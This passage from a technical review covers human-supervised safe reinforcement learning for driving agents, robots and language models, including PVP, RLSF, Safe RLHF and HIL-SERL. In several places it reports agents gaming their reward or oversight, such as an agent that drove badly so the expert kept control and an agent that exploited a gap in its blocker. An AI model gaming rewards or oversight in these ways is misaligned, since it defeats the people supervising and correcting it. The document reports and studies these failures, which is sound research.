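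In the published version, doubling the expert's tolerance barely changes the bound, while missing ten times as many dangers raises it fivefold. With a single ε, doubling the tolerance doubles the bound, and inattention barely changes it. Someone using the published version would therefore choose to give experts more breaks, whereas someone using a single ε would choose to train them to be stricter.

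Neither version of the bound gives a good estimate of actual violations. HACO's rate of one violation per 1,000 training steps corresponds to a V of about 0.1, a hundredth of what the single-ε bound allows for the attentive expert. The bound is this loose because the proof adds up the risk over the whole area of permitted actions, as if the agent took all of them. The agent takes only one action at a time, so the probabilities of its possible actions can't add up to more than 1. Using this fact in the proof removes K′ from the bound.

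The definition of κ causes a more serious problem. In the proof, κ is the area of the unsafe actions that the expert would allow, not the probability that the agent takes one. A practised agent may choose nearly the same action every time it reaches a given state. If the expert wrongly allows that action, the agent can keep taking it even when κ is small. The Road Runner agent in the HIRL experiments exploited a gap of this kind by repeatedly returning to the one corner where its Blocker failed.

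A later theorem avoids both problems. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, define κ as a limit on the probability that the agent's action is unsafe and the expert doesn't intervene. They write ψ for the fraction of steps on which the expert is in control, and show that

V ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ).

If ε and κ are both 0.001 and the expert drives 27% of the time, the bound is 0.13. Increasing κ to 0.01 raises the bound to 1.03. A permissive expert now matters only if some of the extra actions the expert allows are unsafe, because that raises κ.

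Even this bound may be too optimistic, because its εψ term is valid only if the expert makes no more mistakes during takeovers than at other times, and takeovers tend to start when the car is already in trouble.

In the EGPO experiments, raising η above 0.05 made the guardian reject more actions, and the agent performed worse because it had less freedom to explore.

### Scoring actions +1 and −1

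The same paper introduced a new training method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which the team first presented in 2023. HACO's training pushes the scores of the expert's and the agent's actions apart without fixing how far. PVP gives them targets, +1 for the expert's action a_h and −1 for the agent's rejected action a_n, by minimising

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_n) + 1]².

PVP also trains each action's score to match γ times the best score available in the next state. With γ = 0.99, an action ten steps before one with a score of +1 gets about 0.90.

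Peng and colleagues found that a simpler method, giving the agent a reward of +1 whenever the expert drives, taught it nothing useful. The agent could get the most reward by driving so badly that the expert never gave back control.

PVP may have a weaker form of the same problem. Its rule uses the best action in the next state, so an action that leads to a takeover gets the +1 from the expert's correction instead of the −1 from the agent's mistake. PVP therefore teaches the agent how to recover from trouble more directly than how to avoid it.

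PVP makes two other changes to use the expert better. It draws half of every training batch from takeovers, because they become a tiny share of the data as the agent improves and training can overwrite what they taught. It also removes the randomness from the agent's actions, because people found a jittery car exhausting to supervise. When Peng and colleagues put the randomness back in a CARLA experiment, the expert had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600, and the success rate fell from 73% to 20%. Participants said the constant wobbling made it hard to react when the car suddenly headed for the side of the road.

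The main comparison used MetaDrive with a keyboard:

| Method | Steps driven by the expert | Total steps | Violations in training | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% |
| IWR | 35,800 | 45,000 | 52 | 46.5% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 13.9% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 85.7% |

PVP needed the least driving from the expert and produced by far the best driver, although it had more violations in training than HG-DAgger or IWR. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned a driving task in 16 minutes with 1,200 steps of driving from the expert.

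In Peng and colleagues' tests, HACO completed 36% of test drives after training with a steering wheel, far below the 83% that Li and colleagues had reported with the same device. It completed 14% after training with a keyboard and none with a gamepad. Peng and colleagues explain that people push a gamepad's stick to its limits and that HACO, which has no fixed scale for its scores, handles such extreme inputs badly, but this doesn't explain the result with the wheel.

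The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the gap of 47 percentage points between their tests of it. Different participants or settings might be responsible. A gap this large is a reason not to rely on any single figure from these experiments. Peng and colleagues also reported results from the best version saved during each run, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would in practice.

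### How attentive the expert really is

In HACO's theorem, the expert's decision to intervene is a fixed function of the state and the agent's action. The theorem therefore assumes that the expert would respond to the same dangerous turn in the same way in the first minute and the fiftieth, even when tired or distracted.

The PVP experiments cast doubt on the assumption that κ and ε describe the expert alone. With the same method and number of steps, training had 12 violations when the expert used a steering wheel, 21 with a gamepad and 77 with a keyboard.

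They also allow a rough estimate of κ. A person who drove alone for 30,000 steps had 39 violations, or 0.0013 per step. At that rate, about 19 of the 77 violations in PVP's keyboard training would have happened during the 14,600 steps that the expert drove. The other 58 would be dangers that the expert did not stop in time, which makes κ about 0.0015 per step. The true figure may be lower, because people probably crash more often during a rescue than in ordinary driving.

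These experts had good conditions for staying alert, since no session lasted longer than an hour and everyone rested for at least three hours afterwards. All five participants in PVP's user study were students in their twenties with driving licences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people are available and attentive throughout training.

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when this assumption fails. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber struck and killed a woman crossing the road outside a crosswalk on the evening of 18 March 2018. The NTSB also records that an operator was in the driver's seat to supervise the system and had been operating the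 car for about 19 minutes.

The board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It found that she was "visually distracted throughout her trip by her personal cellphone", as Laing reported in *The Detroit News*. At ten decisions a second, 19 minutes is 11,400 steps. κ might be tiny on average across many operators and still be close to the agent's full rate of unsafe actions throughout one drive.

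This clustering matters because most dangers last more than one step. Suppose a danger is visible for three seconds, or 30 steps, and the expert has a 50% chance of overlooking it at each step. If those chances were independent, the expert would overlook it at all 30 steps only about once in a billion times. But an expert who is looking at a phone for those three seconds overlooks it at every step.

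The operator was also the only protection against hitting a jaywalker. According to Fortune (2019), which relied on the investigators' documents, the car's software was not programmed to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The expert's and the agent's errors do the most harm when they coincide, and it is hard to estimate how often that happens from the average error rate of each.

The NTSB also blamed Uber. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the board asked federal regulators to create a review process for test vehicles before they go on public roads. κ therefore depends on the employer as well as the operator, for instance on whether the company checks that operators are watching the road.

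One crash can't show how often operators stop paying attention. The operator's job also differed from the HACO expert's. HACO's expert drives more than a quarter of the time, which makes it hard to lose focus. Someone who supervises a fairly competent car may have nothing to do for long periods, and HACO's agent becomes more like that car as it learns.

### When takeovers become rare

The proportion of steps on which HACO's expert took over fell during training, as Li and colleagues intended. A missed intervention requires the agent to attempt something unsafe and the expert to miss it, so κ can be written as

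κ = u × m,

where u is the probability that the agent's action is unsafe and m is the fraction of unsafe actions that the expert misses. Suppose that a beginner attempts something unsafe on 1% of steps and the expert misses 10% of those, so κ is 0.001. Later, the agent attempts something unsafe on only 0.1% of steps, but the expert has become bored and misses half of them. κ is now 0.0005. Each danger is five times as likely to get past the expert, but the car is twice as safe overall.

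Training can therefore become safer even while the expert becomes less reliable. In this example, the expert's miss rate, m, would have to rise more than tenfold to outweigh the agent's improvement, which is impossible because it started at 10%. But if the expert had started by missing only 1% of dangers, m could rise 50-fold, and the car would then be less safe than at the start.

There are two reasons to expect m to rise. People who rarely have to act have less reason to keep watching. The remaining dangers are also likely to be harder, because the agent has already learned to avoid those the expert often corrected. They include unusual situations and dangers the expert has never noticed.

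None of these experiments measured whether m rises. Researchers could test it by adding dangers to the simulation at known times and counting how many the expert misses. To show with 95% confidence that an expert misses fewer than 1% of dangers, they would need the expert to catch about 300 without a miss. Fitting those into a 50-minute session would mean one every ten seconds, too often for the expert to get bored, so testing attention to rare dangers would take many long, dull sessions.

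A rise in m also affects what the agent learns, because PVP's balanced batches make good use of rare takeovers but can't include ones that never happened.

### Showing the expert what happens next

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) is meant to make supervision easier by showing the expert the path the car will follow if it keeps repeating its current action (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025, *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*). The expert no longer has to imagine where the car is going, and can take over before it gets into trouble.

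Early takeovers, like good demonstrations, leave the training data without examples of what to do right next to a barrier. PPL fills this gap with predicted states. When the expert takes over, PPL assumes that the expert's action would also be better than the agent's in each of the next L states along the predicted path. With L = 10, one takeover provides ten extra comparisons without extra work from the expert.

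Training then raises the probability of the expert's action, a⁺, relative to the agent's, a⁻, by minimising

−log σ(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The agent also learns to copy what the expert did in the states that really occurred.

The extra comparisons are guesses. If a car is drifting towards a barrier, steering gently away is the right action now and probably still better than doing nothing half a second later, but a second after that the car may need to brake hard instead. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the agent's performance and the expert's depends on how well the comparisons cover the states the agent visits and on how accurate the labels are. Increasing L improves coverage but makes the labels less accurate.

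Cai and colleagues tested PPL on simulated driving and robot manipulation, with both trained programs and real people as experts. PPL learned much faster than PVP in three test environments, and they report that it needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring. Tests with programs can show that the extra comparisons speed up learning, but finding out whether the display of the predicted path helps experts notice danger requires real people. The display might also make some dangers easier to miss, because an expert who sees a clear predicted path has less reason to look at the pedestrian who is about to step into it.

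*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* goes further and removes the need to watch, because the agent asks for help when it predicts that a human would have stepped in. In MetaDrive, the usual alternative, a fixed threshold on the agent's uncertainty, poorly matched when experts stepped in and did not adapt as the agent improved. A learned rule can adapt, and it doesn't get tired. But it learns from people's interventions, so if they overlooked a danger, the agent may learn that it doesn't need help there.

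## Learning a safety cost from labels on simulated vehicles and language models

The experts who trained the cars in HACO and PVP had to react within moments. An expert who labels recordings can pause, rewind and take breaks. A safety cost learned from those labels can then replace the expert during training. An agent has to act before anyone can label its behaviour, so researchers have tried this mostly in simulators, or on text that no user will read.

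### A limit on the average

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that earns the most expected reward, J_r(π), while keeping the expected safety cost per episode, J_c(π), at or below a limit d. A common training method combines the two with a multiplier λ and maximises

J_r(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d].

After each batch of experience, the algorithm raises λ if the safety cost was above d and lowers it if the cost was below d, but never to less than zero. The penalty-only agents in the Atari experiments had a fixed penalty, whereas this penalty grows until the agent stays within the limit. Nothing blocks the agent's actions, however, so it still learns the limit by exceeding it.

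Suppose a scrape has a safety cost of 1, hitting a pedestrian has a safety cost of 1,000, and the limit is an average of 1 per drive. A car meets this limit if it scrapes a bollard once on every drive, or if it hits a pedestrian once in every 1,000 drives and otherwise drives perfectly. In general, if safety costs are never negative, a limit of d allows an event with a safety cost of k to happen up to d/k times per drive on average.

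Assigning a safety cost of a million to hitting a pedestrian would reduce the permitted rate to one in a million drives, but the algorithm would have to control an event that almost never appears in its data. Even at a rate of one in 1,000 drives, a batch of 100 drives has about a 90% chance of containing no pedestrian collision. The measured safety cost is then zero, so λ falls and the agent is penalized less for unsafe driving.

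### One label for a whole recording

Someone also has to define the safety cost. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a formula covering every aggressive lane change and risky overtake would be hard to write. Their algorithm, RLSF, learns this cost from labels instead. The agent collects recordings, an expert labels some of them, and a classifier learns which steps are unsafe. The policy then trains with the classifier's predictions as the safety cost, and the cycle repeats.

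The program divides each recording into segments of a set length, and the expert marks a segment unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. In simple tasks, a segment can be a whole episode, so one label covers up to 1,000 steps. This saves the expert a lot of work, but the classifier must then infer which steps were unsafe.

Chirra and colleagues found that training quickly became unstable with the obvious way of predicting the label, which is to multiply together the estimated probabilities that each step is safe. Over 500 steps, the product is only 0.7% if each step is 99% likely to be safe, and practically zero if each is 90% likely.

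They instead give every step the label of its segment and let the contradictions average out. If a step appears g times in safe segments and b times in unsafe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is

g / (g + b),

and the classifier treats it as unsafe if this is below one half. Suppose driving down the middle of a lane appears in 300 safe segments and 200 unsafe ones. Its estimate is 0.6, so it counts as safe. Driving just beside a barrier might appear in 50 safe segments and 200 unsafe ones, because cars often pass through that strip on their way into the barrier. Its estimate is 0.2, so the classifier flags it even if nothing bad happens there. The agent then keeps a wider distance than it needs to, which may cost it some reward.

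If the expert never makes a mistake, the only errors are safe steps marked as unsafe, because a safe segment can't contain an unsafe step. Chirra and colleagues prove that, in this case, a policy that meets the limit under the learned safety cost also meets it under the true one, as long as the feedback covers every state.

If an expert misses dangers at random, the classifier still flags a dangerous step that the expert catches more than half the time. Like Griffith and colleagues' formula, the classifier does not protect against mistakes that an expert makes consistently.

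The agent's own behaviour also affects which errors get corrected. If the classifier wrongly flags a safe area as dangerous, the agent avoids it and never collects the recordings that would correct the error. The agent does enter dangerous areas that the classifier wrongly marks as safe, which gives the expert another chance to label them. Chirra and colleagues suspect that avoiding wrongly flagged areas made their agent overly cautious when they kept only about two rounds of feedback.

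### Which recordings to show the expert

RLSF shows the expert only recordings that contain enough new states. It converts each state into a short code that similar states share, and counts a state as new if its code has not appeared in any recording the expert has already seen. The number of requests falls automatically as the agent reaches fewer new states.

In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 recordings and produced better results than choosing 2,000 at random or choosing the 2,000 that the classifier was least sure about. The classifier was less accurate on recordings with many new states, which supports asking about those first.

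The rule depends on states but not actions, because including actions made the results worse. An unfamiliar action in a familiar state therefore doesn't trigger a request unless it leads to an unfamiliar state. A familiar state with a wrong label doesn't trigger one either, whereas ThriftyDAgger's risk test could still call in the expert when the state is familiar.

### Label counts and remaining violations

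Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety tasks, and on similar simulations. In the Circle tasks, a robot must drive in a circle without crossing either of two boundary lines. Half Cheetah and Walker are legged robots with a speed limit. In Goal and Push, a robot must avoid obstacles while reaching a target or pushing a block to it. The last column of the table gives the best run of an agent that had access to the true safety cost, while the RLSF figures are averages over six runs.

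| Task | Recordings labelled | Labels | Violations allowed per episode | RLSF's violations per episode | Violations with the true safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | 890 | 890 | 0 | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Car Circle | 1,063 | 1,063 | 0 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,113 | 4,113 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Walker | 4,170 | 4,170 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Point Goal | 7,892 | 7.9 million | 40 | 35.1 | 34.2 |
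| Car Goal | 3,867 | 3.9 million | 40 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| Point Push | 6,409 | 6.4 million | 35 | 30.5 | 26.1 |

The learned safety cost worked nearly as well as the true one in most of these tasks, and sometimes better. But none of the four agents with a limit of zero met it, even when trained with the true safety cost. Much of the remaining risk therefore comes from policy training, and better labels would not remove it. The Point Goal agent met its limit of 40 violations per episode but still caused 35.

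The number of labels varies so much because the Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step. Contact with an obstacle is brief, so a single label for a 1,000-step episode gives little information about when it happened. If an expert took 0.8 seconds per label, as in Pong, the 7.9 million labels for Point Goal would take about 1,750 hours. Marking unsafe stretches of video would be quicker, but someone would still have to watch all 7,892 episodes. By contrast, 890 whole-episode labels at a minute each would take about 15 hours.

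A script, rather than a person, supplied all the labels without error, using the true safety cost. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that tests with people would be valuable.

They also trained cars to change lanes, get past a blocked road and overtake despite oncoming traffic. The safety cost covered speeding, leaving the road, driving backwards and getting too close to other vehicles. Cars trained with RLSF were about as safe as those trained with the true safety cost and far safer than those trained on reward alone, even though that reward included a 100-point penalty for a collision.

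These tasks also needed labels on every step, but for a different reason. At first, the agent drove so badly that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe, and the classifier needs safe examples to learn what is safe. Each of the three scenarios took between about 290,000 and 620,000 labels.

Labels collected for one agent can help train another. Chirra and colleagues used the safety cost learned with the simple Point robot to train Doggo, a robot that is harder to control, without any new feedback. In the Circle task, Doggo broke the rule on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained with the true safety cost, but it earned about a quarter less reward. To make the transfer possible, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the classifier's inputs, so this approach would not work for a danger that depends on speed.

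### Why safe demonstrations did not produce safe agents

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses a method called SafeQIL to test whether experts who can do a task safely need to be shown unsafe behaviour at all. The agent receives the task reward and practises for a million steps, but its only information about safety comes from 40 human demonstrations per task.

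SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability φ that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. In effect, the agent's reward r becomes

φr + (1 − φ) log φ.

In a state with φ = 0.9, the agent keeps 90% of its reward and incurs almost no penalty, while in a state with φ = 0.1 it keeps 10% and incurs a penalty of about 2.1. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a comparable demonstrated one.

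The human demonstrators had a safety cost of zero in all four tasks. None of the agents did:

| Task | SAC's safety cost, trained on reward alone | SafeQIL's safety cost | Human reward | SafeQIL's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Point Circle | 392.2 | 29.3 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| Car Button | 299.3 | 70.1 | 14.1 | −3.8 |
| Car Push | 245.4 | 57.2 | 7.5 | −0.6 |

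SafeQIL was much safer than an agent with no safety information, especially in Point Circle, where the only danger is crossing a boundary. In the two car tasks, it was neither safe nor successful. VICRL, an older method that tries to infer the constraint itself, did better in Point Circle, with a safety cost of 5.5, but its safety cost in Point Goal was 63.0, higher than that of the agent with no safety information.

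Demonstrations don't show whether the expert avoided a place because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way. As in behaviour cloning, the agent also ends up in places the expert never had to recover from.

With eight times as many demonstrations, SafeQIL's safety cost rose to 43.9 in Point Goal and 77.3 in Car Push. The results varied a lot between the three runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected improvement. Papadopoulos and Vouros suggest that the demonstrator's habits drifted between recording sessions, so the agent had to learn from conflicting examples.

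They also tuned SafeQIL's settings for each task to better balance reward and safety cost. This requires measuring the safety cost, which someone with only demonstrations could not do. The figures may therefore overstate how well the method would perform in practice.

### Paying for the right kind of feedback

A label, a correction and a demonstration take different amounts of effort, so an agent could choose which to request. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, let the agent score each format by

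ψ / (V × C) + √(log t / n).

Here ψ is the probability that the expert will respond in that format, and C is the time or effort the response takes. V measures how much the agent's model still disagrees with the expert's answers after learning from them, so V is lower for formats the agent learns from more effectively. The second term favours formats that have received few responses (n) by round t.

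Suppose that, when asked, the expert gives corrections 80% of the time at a price of 4, with V = 0.1, and approvals 90% of the time at a price of 1, with V = 0.6. Without the second term, corrections score 2.0 and approvals 1.5, so the agent asks for a correction despite the higher price. At a price of 6, corrections would score 1.3 and the agent would ask for approval instead.

In four simulated domains, this method matched or beat the alternatives at avoiding side effects such as broken vases. When limited to a single format, the agent needed the fewest responses with corrections, but these required the expert's constant attention. Approvals were less demanding, but the agent needed more of them. Combining formats often helped, though the best order differed between tasks, which supports letting the agent choose.

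The method assumes that the expert always answers correctly and that the effort each feedback format requires is known and never changes. But the tenth correction in a row probably takes an expert more effort than the first. Programs supplied most of the feedback in these tests, so the tests don't show whether real experts would find the agent's choices less tiring.

An expert can also give useful feedback without knowing exactly what the robot should do. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let people correct a robot by indicating only a direction, such as "left". Each correction rules out some of the possible safety constraints. If each one ruled out half of those remaining, 20 corrections would leave about a millionth of the original set.

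The method needed only tens of corrections, including on a real robot arm that poured water. It needs so few partly because engineers supply a model of how the robot moves and a list of features from which to build the constraint. If no combination of those features fits the corrections, the method can detect this and report failure, which is safer than settling on a wrong constraint. The method also assumes that people correct the robot while it is still safe, with an emergency stop in case they act too late.

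People can compare two recordings instead of labelling each one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a safety cost from such preferences and then trains the policy with a multiplier.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers use much the same method to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and a reward model learned from people's comparisons scores each response. If people only choose the better response overall in each pair, they have to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for a more helpful answer. For a question about how to commit a crime, for example, a more complete answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer.

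Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked workers to judge helpfulness and harm separately. Workers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then said which of two responses was more helpful and which was less harmful. Workers agreed more often on these separate judgments (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%), but they still disagreed about a third of the time.

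The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harm judgements trained a second model, which gives each response y a safety cost C(y). For a pair in which y₁ is more harmful than y₂, training minimises

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks the two responses. The others push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Without them, the model would learn that one of two harmful answers is milder but not that both are unacceptable.

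Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a safety cost of at most zero, but this was hard to train for, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a limit on every possible response is hard to impose on a neural network.

This compromise is riskier here than in the driving example, because harmless responses have negative safety costs. Nine responses at −2 and one at +18 average zero, so very safe responses can offset a very harmful one. The d/k rule doesn't apply here, because it requires nonnegative safety costs. Dai and colleagues included an adjustable margin that can require the average to be well below zero, which makes the limit stricter but still allows safe responses to offset harmful ones.

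Dai and colleagues also compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights for balancing helpfulness against harm, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and the moderate ones improved both goals less than the adjustable multiplier did.

### Harmful responses before and after

Training started from Alpaca-7B, a small model by today's standards, and went through three rounds. In each round, researchers collected new responses and judgements and trained new versions of both scoring models. From the second round on, they also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that succeeded. This directly addressed distribution shift by exposing the scoring models to situations the original prompts had missed.

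Workers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model considerably more helpful, so the drop in harmful responses didn't come simply from refusing everything.

Many of the evaluation prompts were designed to provoke harm, so the rate of harmful responses was probably lower in ordinary use. If failures were independent, a person who sent 100 such prompts would still have about a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful response. The measured rate also counts a rude remark and dangerous instructions as one failure each.

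The safety-cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. The later responses may have been harder to judge because they came from a safer model and from prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. In HIRL, an expert found it harder to collect dangerous examples as the agent improved. Dai and colleagues reduced that problem by using these prompts.

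The financial cost of the feedback was reportedly substantial, though each prompt yielded several comparisons. Three responses give three pairs, and six give 15. Nobody outside the project had to see the harmful responses produced during training, so the method could learn from them with little danger to the public.

### Later versions for language models

Safe RLHF provides no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to respect its limit, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which develops a version meant to provide one. That guarantee still relies on the learned safety cost, so it can't cover a harm that the safety-cost model fails to recognise.

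*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. It adjusts the multiplier according to a moving average of the safety cost. Averaging keeps training steady, but it also means one severely harmful response among many harmless ones hardly changes the multiplier.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, SafeDPO and RAD. SafeDPO replaces the reinforcement learning step with supervised learning, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of safety costs. RAD is the most relevant to rare severe harms, because two models with the same average cost can have very different distributions. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against safety cost while the model generates a response.

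The feedback collected for Safe RLHF is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model with Safe RLHF's objective and the reward and safety-cost models that its developers released. Reusing these models spreads the cost of collecting feedback over many projects, but it also carries the labelling mistakes into each one, and a test that uses the same safety-cost model won't reveal them.

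### From responses to actions

These methods assign a single safety cost to each finished response. Robots and language models that use tools take many actions before they finish, and an early action may already have caused harm by then.

*SafeDojo* (2026) sets a limit on safety cost for robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. The robot makes several attempts at a task in a learned simulator. The algorithm compares the attempts on reward and on safety cost separately, then combines the two comparisons with a multiplier. According to the paper, if reward and safety cost are combined before the attempts are compared, a very successful attempt can still look good even if it broke the safety limit.

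Comparing attempts with each other doesn't teach the robot to be safer when all the attempts are equally unsafe. If every attempt in a group knocks over the same glass, they all have the same safety cost. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the difference it multiplies is zero. The robot has to do the task safely at least once before it can learn from the comparison.

Safety is harder to judge when a language model can run programs or send messages, because the same action can be safe or unsafe depending on what the user authorised. Deleting a folder, for example, is a serious breach unless the user asked for it. The safety-cost model and the expert who labels the actions therefore both need information about the agent's permissions as well as its actions.

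As in the work by Chirra and colleagues, the expert must choose between labelling whole runs and labelling individual actions. Marking a run of several hundred actions as unsafe is quick but doesn't identify the action that exceeded the agent's authority, while checking every action takes far longer. A limit on the average safety cost would still allow an occasional serious breach if enough other runs were uneventful. For actions that can't be undone, a permission check adds protection by blocking them beforehand.

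## Human corrections during reinforcement learning on physical robots

A physical robot can bend a pin, crack a part or hit someone's hand while it is learning. Many systems therefore keep an expert at the controls during training to prevent damage and to help the robot when it gets stuck. Recent systems have automated much of that help, but it is hard to tell from their results how well damage is prevented.

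### How HIL-SERL learns from an expert

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, which many later systems extend or use as a comparison. The expert first records 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The robot then practises while the expert watches, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the gripper. A classifier trained for each task gives the robot a reward only when it completes the task.

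HIL-SERL's learning algorithm is off-policy, which means it can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. It estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward after taking action a in state s, by moving the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the action, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and γ is slightly below 1. The formula depends on what happened after action a but not on who chose it, so the robot can learn from demonstrations, takeovers and its own earlier attempts. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and takeovers, much as in PVP.

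The tasks included assembling a timing belt, a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf, flipping an object in a pan, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all tasks. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained to imitate the same amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. HIL-SERL can be faster because it can discover quicker ways to reach the reward instead of copying an expert's hesitations, as imitation does.

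This training takes a lot of human work. In later tests on five tasks, *UniIntervene++* reports that an expert controlled HIL-SERL's robot for an average of 54% of the training steps, which would be over an hour in a two-hour session. An earlier paper from the same laboratory reports an average of 34% on similar tasks. Both papers tested wiping a whiteboard, and the expert's share was 31% in one and 63% in the other. The share evidently depends on more than the learning method, and the expert's habits are probably one factor.

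These averages don't show how the expert's share of control changes during training. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) tracked this share as a robot learned to put a peg in a hole. Its method starts from a fixed imitation policy and learns only a correction to that policy's actions. On an easy version of the task, the expert's share fell almost to zero as the policy improved, while on a harder version the robot needed help for longer. HIL-SERL generally needed more help than Res-HIL on both versions.

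### A penalty for needing help

HIL-SERL rewards the robot only for completing the task. An earlier method, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), instead derives the whole reward from the expert's interventions. The action just before an intervention gets −1 and every other action gets 0. The robot learns to avoid situations that make the expert step in, without needing a separate measure of success.

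With RLIF, the expert's corrections don't have to be good. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to imitate the driver learns to brake at the last moment, whereas RLIF penalises the driving that made braking necessary. This is useful for safety because people can often recognise a danger that they could not skilfully escape. But RLIF depends on their timing, so they must be more likely to step in when the robot is doing badly.

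In simulated tests with programs acting as the experts, RLIF performed two to three times as well on average as the best versions of DAgger, and its lead grew as the experts' own actions got worse. Luo and colleagues also used RLIF on a real robot, with a person intervening.

RLIF's reward does not distinguish between danger and delay. The expert has to interrupt the robot for standing still as well as for nearly colliding, because otherwise it could avoid every penalty by doing nothing, like the car in the HACO experiments that never left its starting point. Both interruptions give a reward of −1, so, ignoring discounting, training favors one near-collision over two stalls.

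Res-HIL combines a reward for success with small penalties for interventions. The last three actions before the expert takes over incur penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, and only the first two takeovers in an episode count, so the total penalty is at most about 0.2, compared with a reward of 10 for success. On the easy peg task, the robot reached 100% success in 8 minutes with these penalties, compared with 92% after 30 minutes without them. But a penalty of 2% of the success reward is too small to steer a robot away from a risky approach that usually works.

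### Automating the routine corrections

The largest recent savings come from programs that do the expert's routine work. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, argue that most human effort in this kind of training goes on attempts that are safe but getting nowhere. Their system estimates the robot's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1, and looks for a stall with

R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ),

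where ΔVᵢ is the change in V that occurred i steps ago and the sum covers the last eight steps. If V is stuck at 0.2, R is about 0.02. If V is rising by 0.01 per step, R is negative. One bad step has less effect than eight, so the robot can pass through a brief setback, such as regrasping an object, without triggering a correction.

A learned model predicts R from the robot's current situation, and a recovery starts when the prediction is high enough. The system finds a similar moment in a stored earlier attempt and retrieves a better state that the robot reached later in that attempt. A recovery policy then steers the robot towards that state. The expert can still take over if the robot does something unsafe or unfamiliar.

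The tasks were picking up an eggplant, inserting a tube, inserting a memory module, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. Across 100 test episodes, 20 per task, UniIntervene succeeded 88 times and HIL-SERL 81 times. That difference could be due to chance, but humans controlled the robot for a much smaller share of training steps with UniIntervene, 14.6% compared with 34.3%.

UniIntervene will probably miss some dangers because it monitors for lack of progress. A robot that presses too hard while a plug slides into its socket is making progress, so R stays low. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that people are still important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures.

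UniIntervene learns its correction rules before training and then keeps them fixed, while UniIntervene++ keeps learning them as the robot improves. A scheduler chooses between three controllers: the robot's own policy, a program that steers back to a demonstrated path, and a program that performs the task through prepared movements such as reaching and gripping. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for using either program, so it learns to use them only when the gain in task reward outweighs the penalty. It must also let the policy act alone at intervals, because the programs' success could otherwise hide how much the policy had improved.

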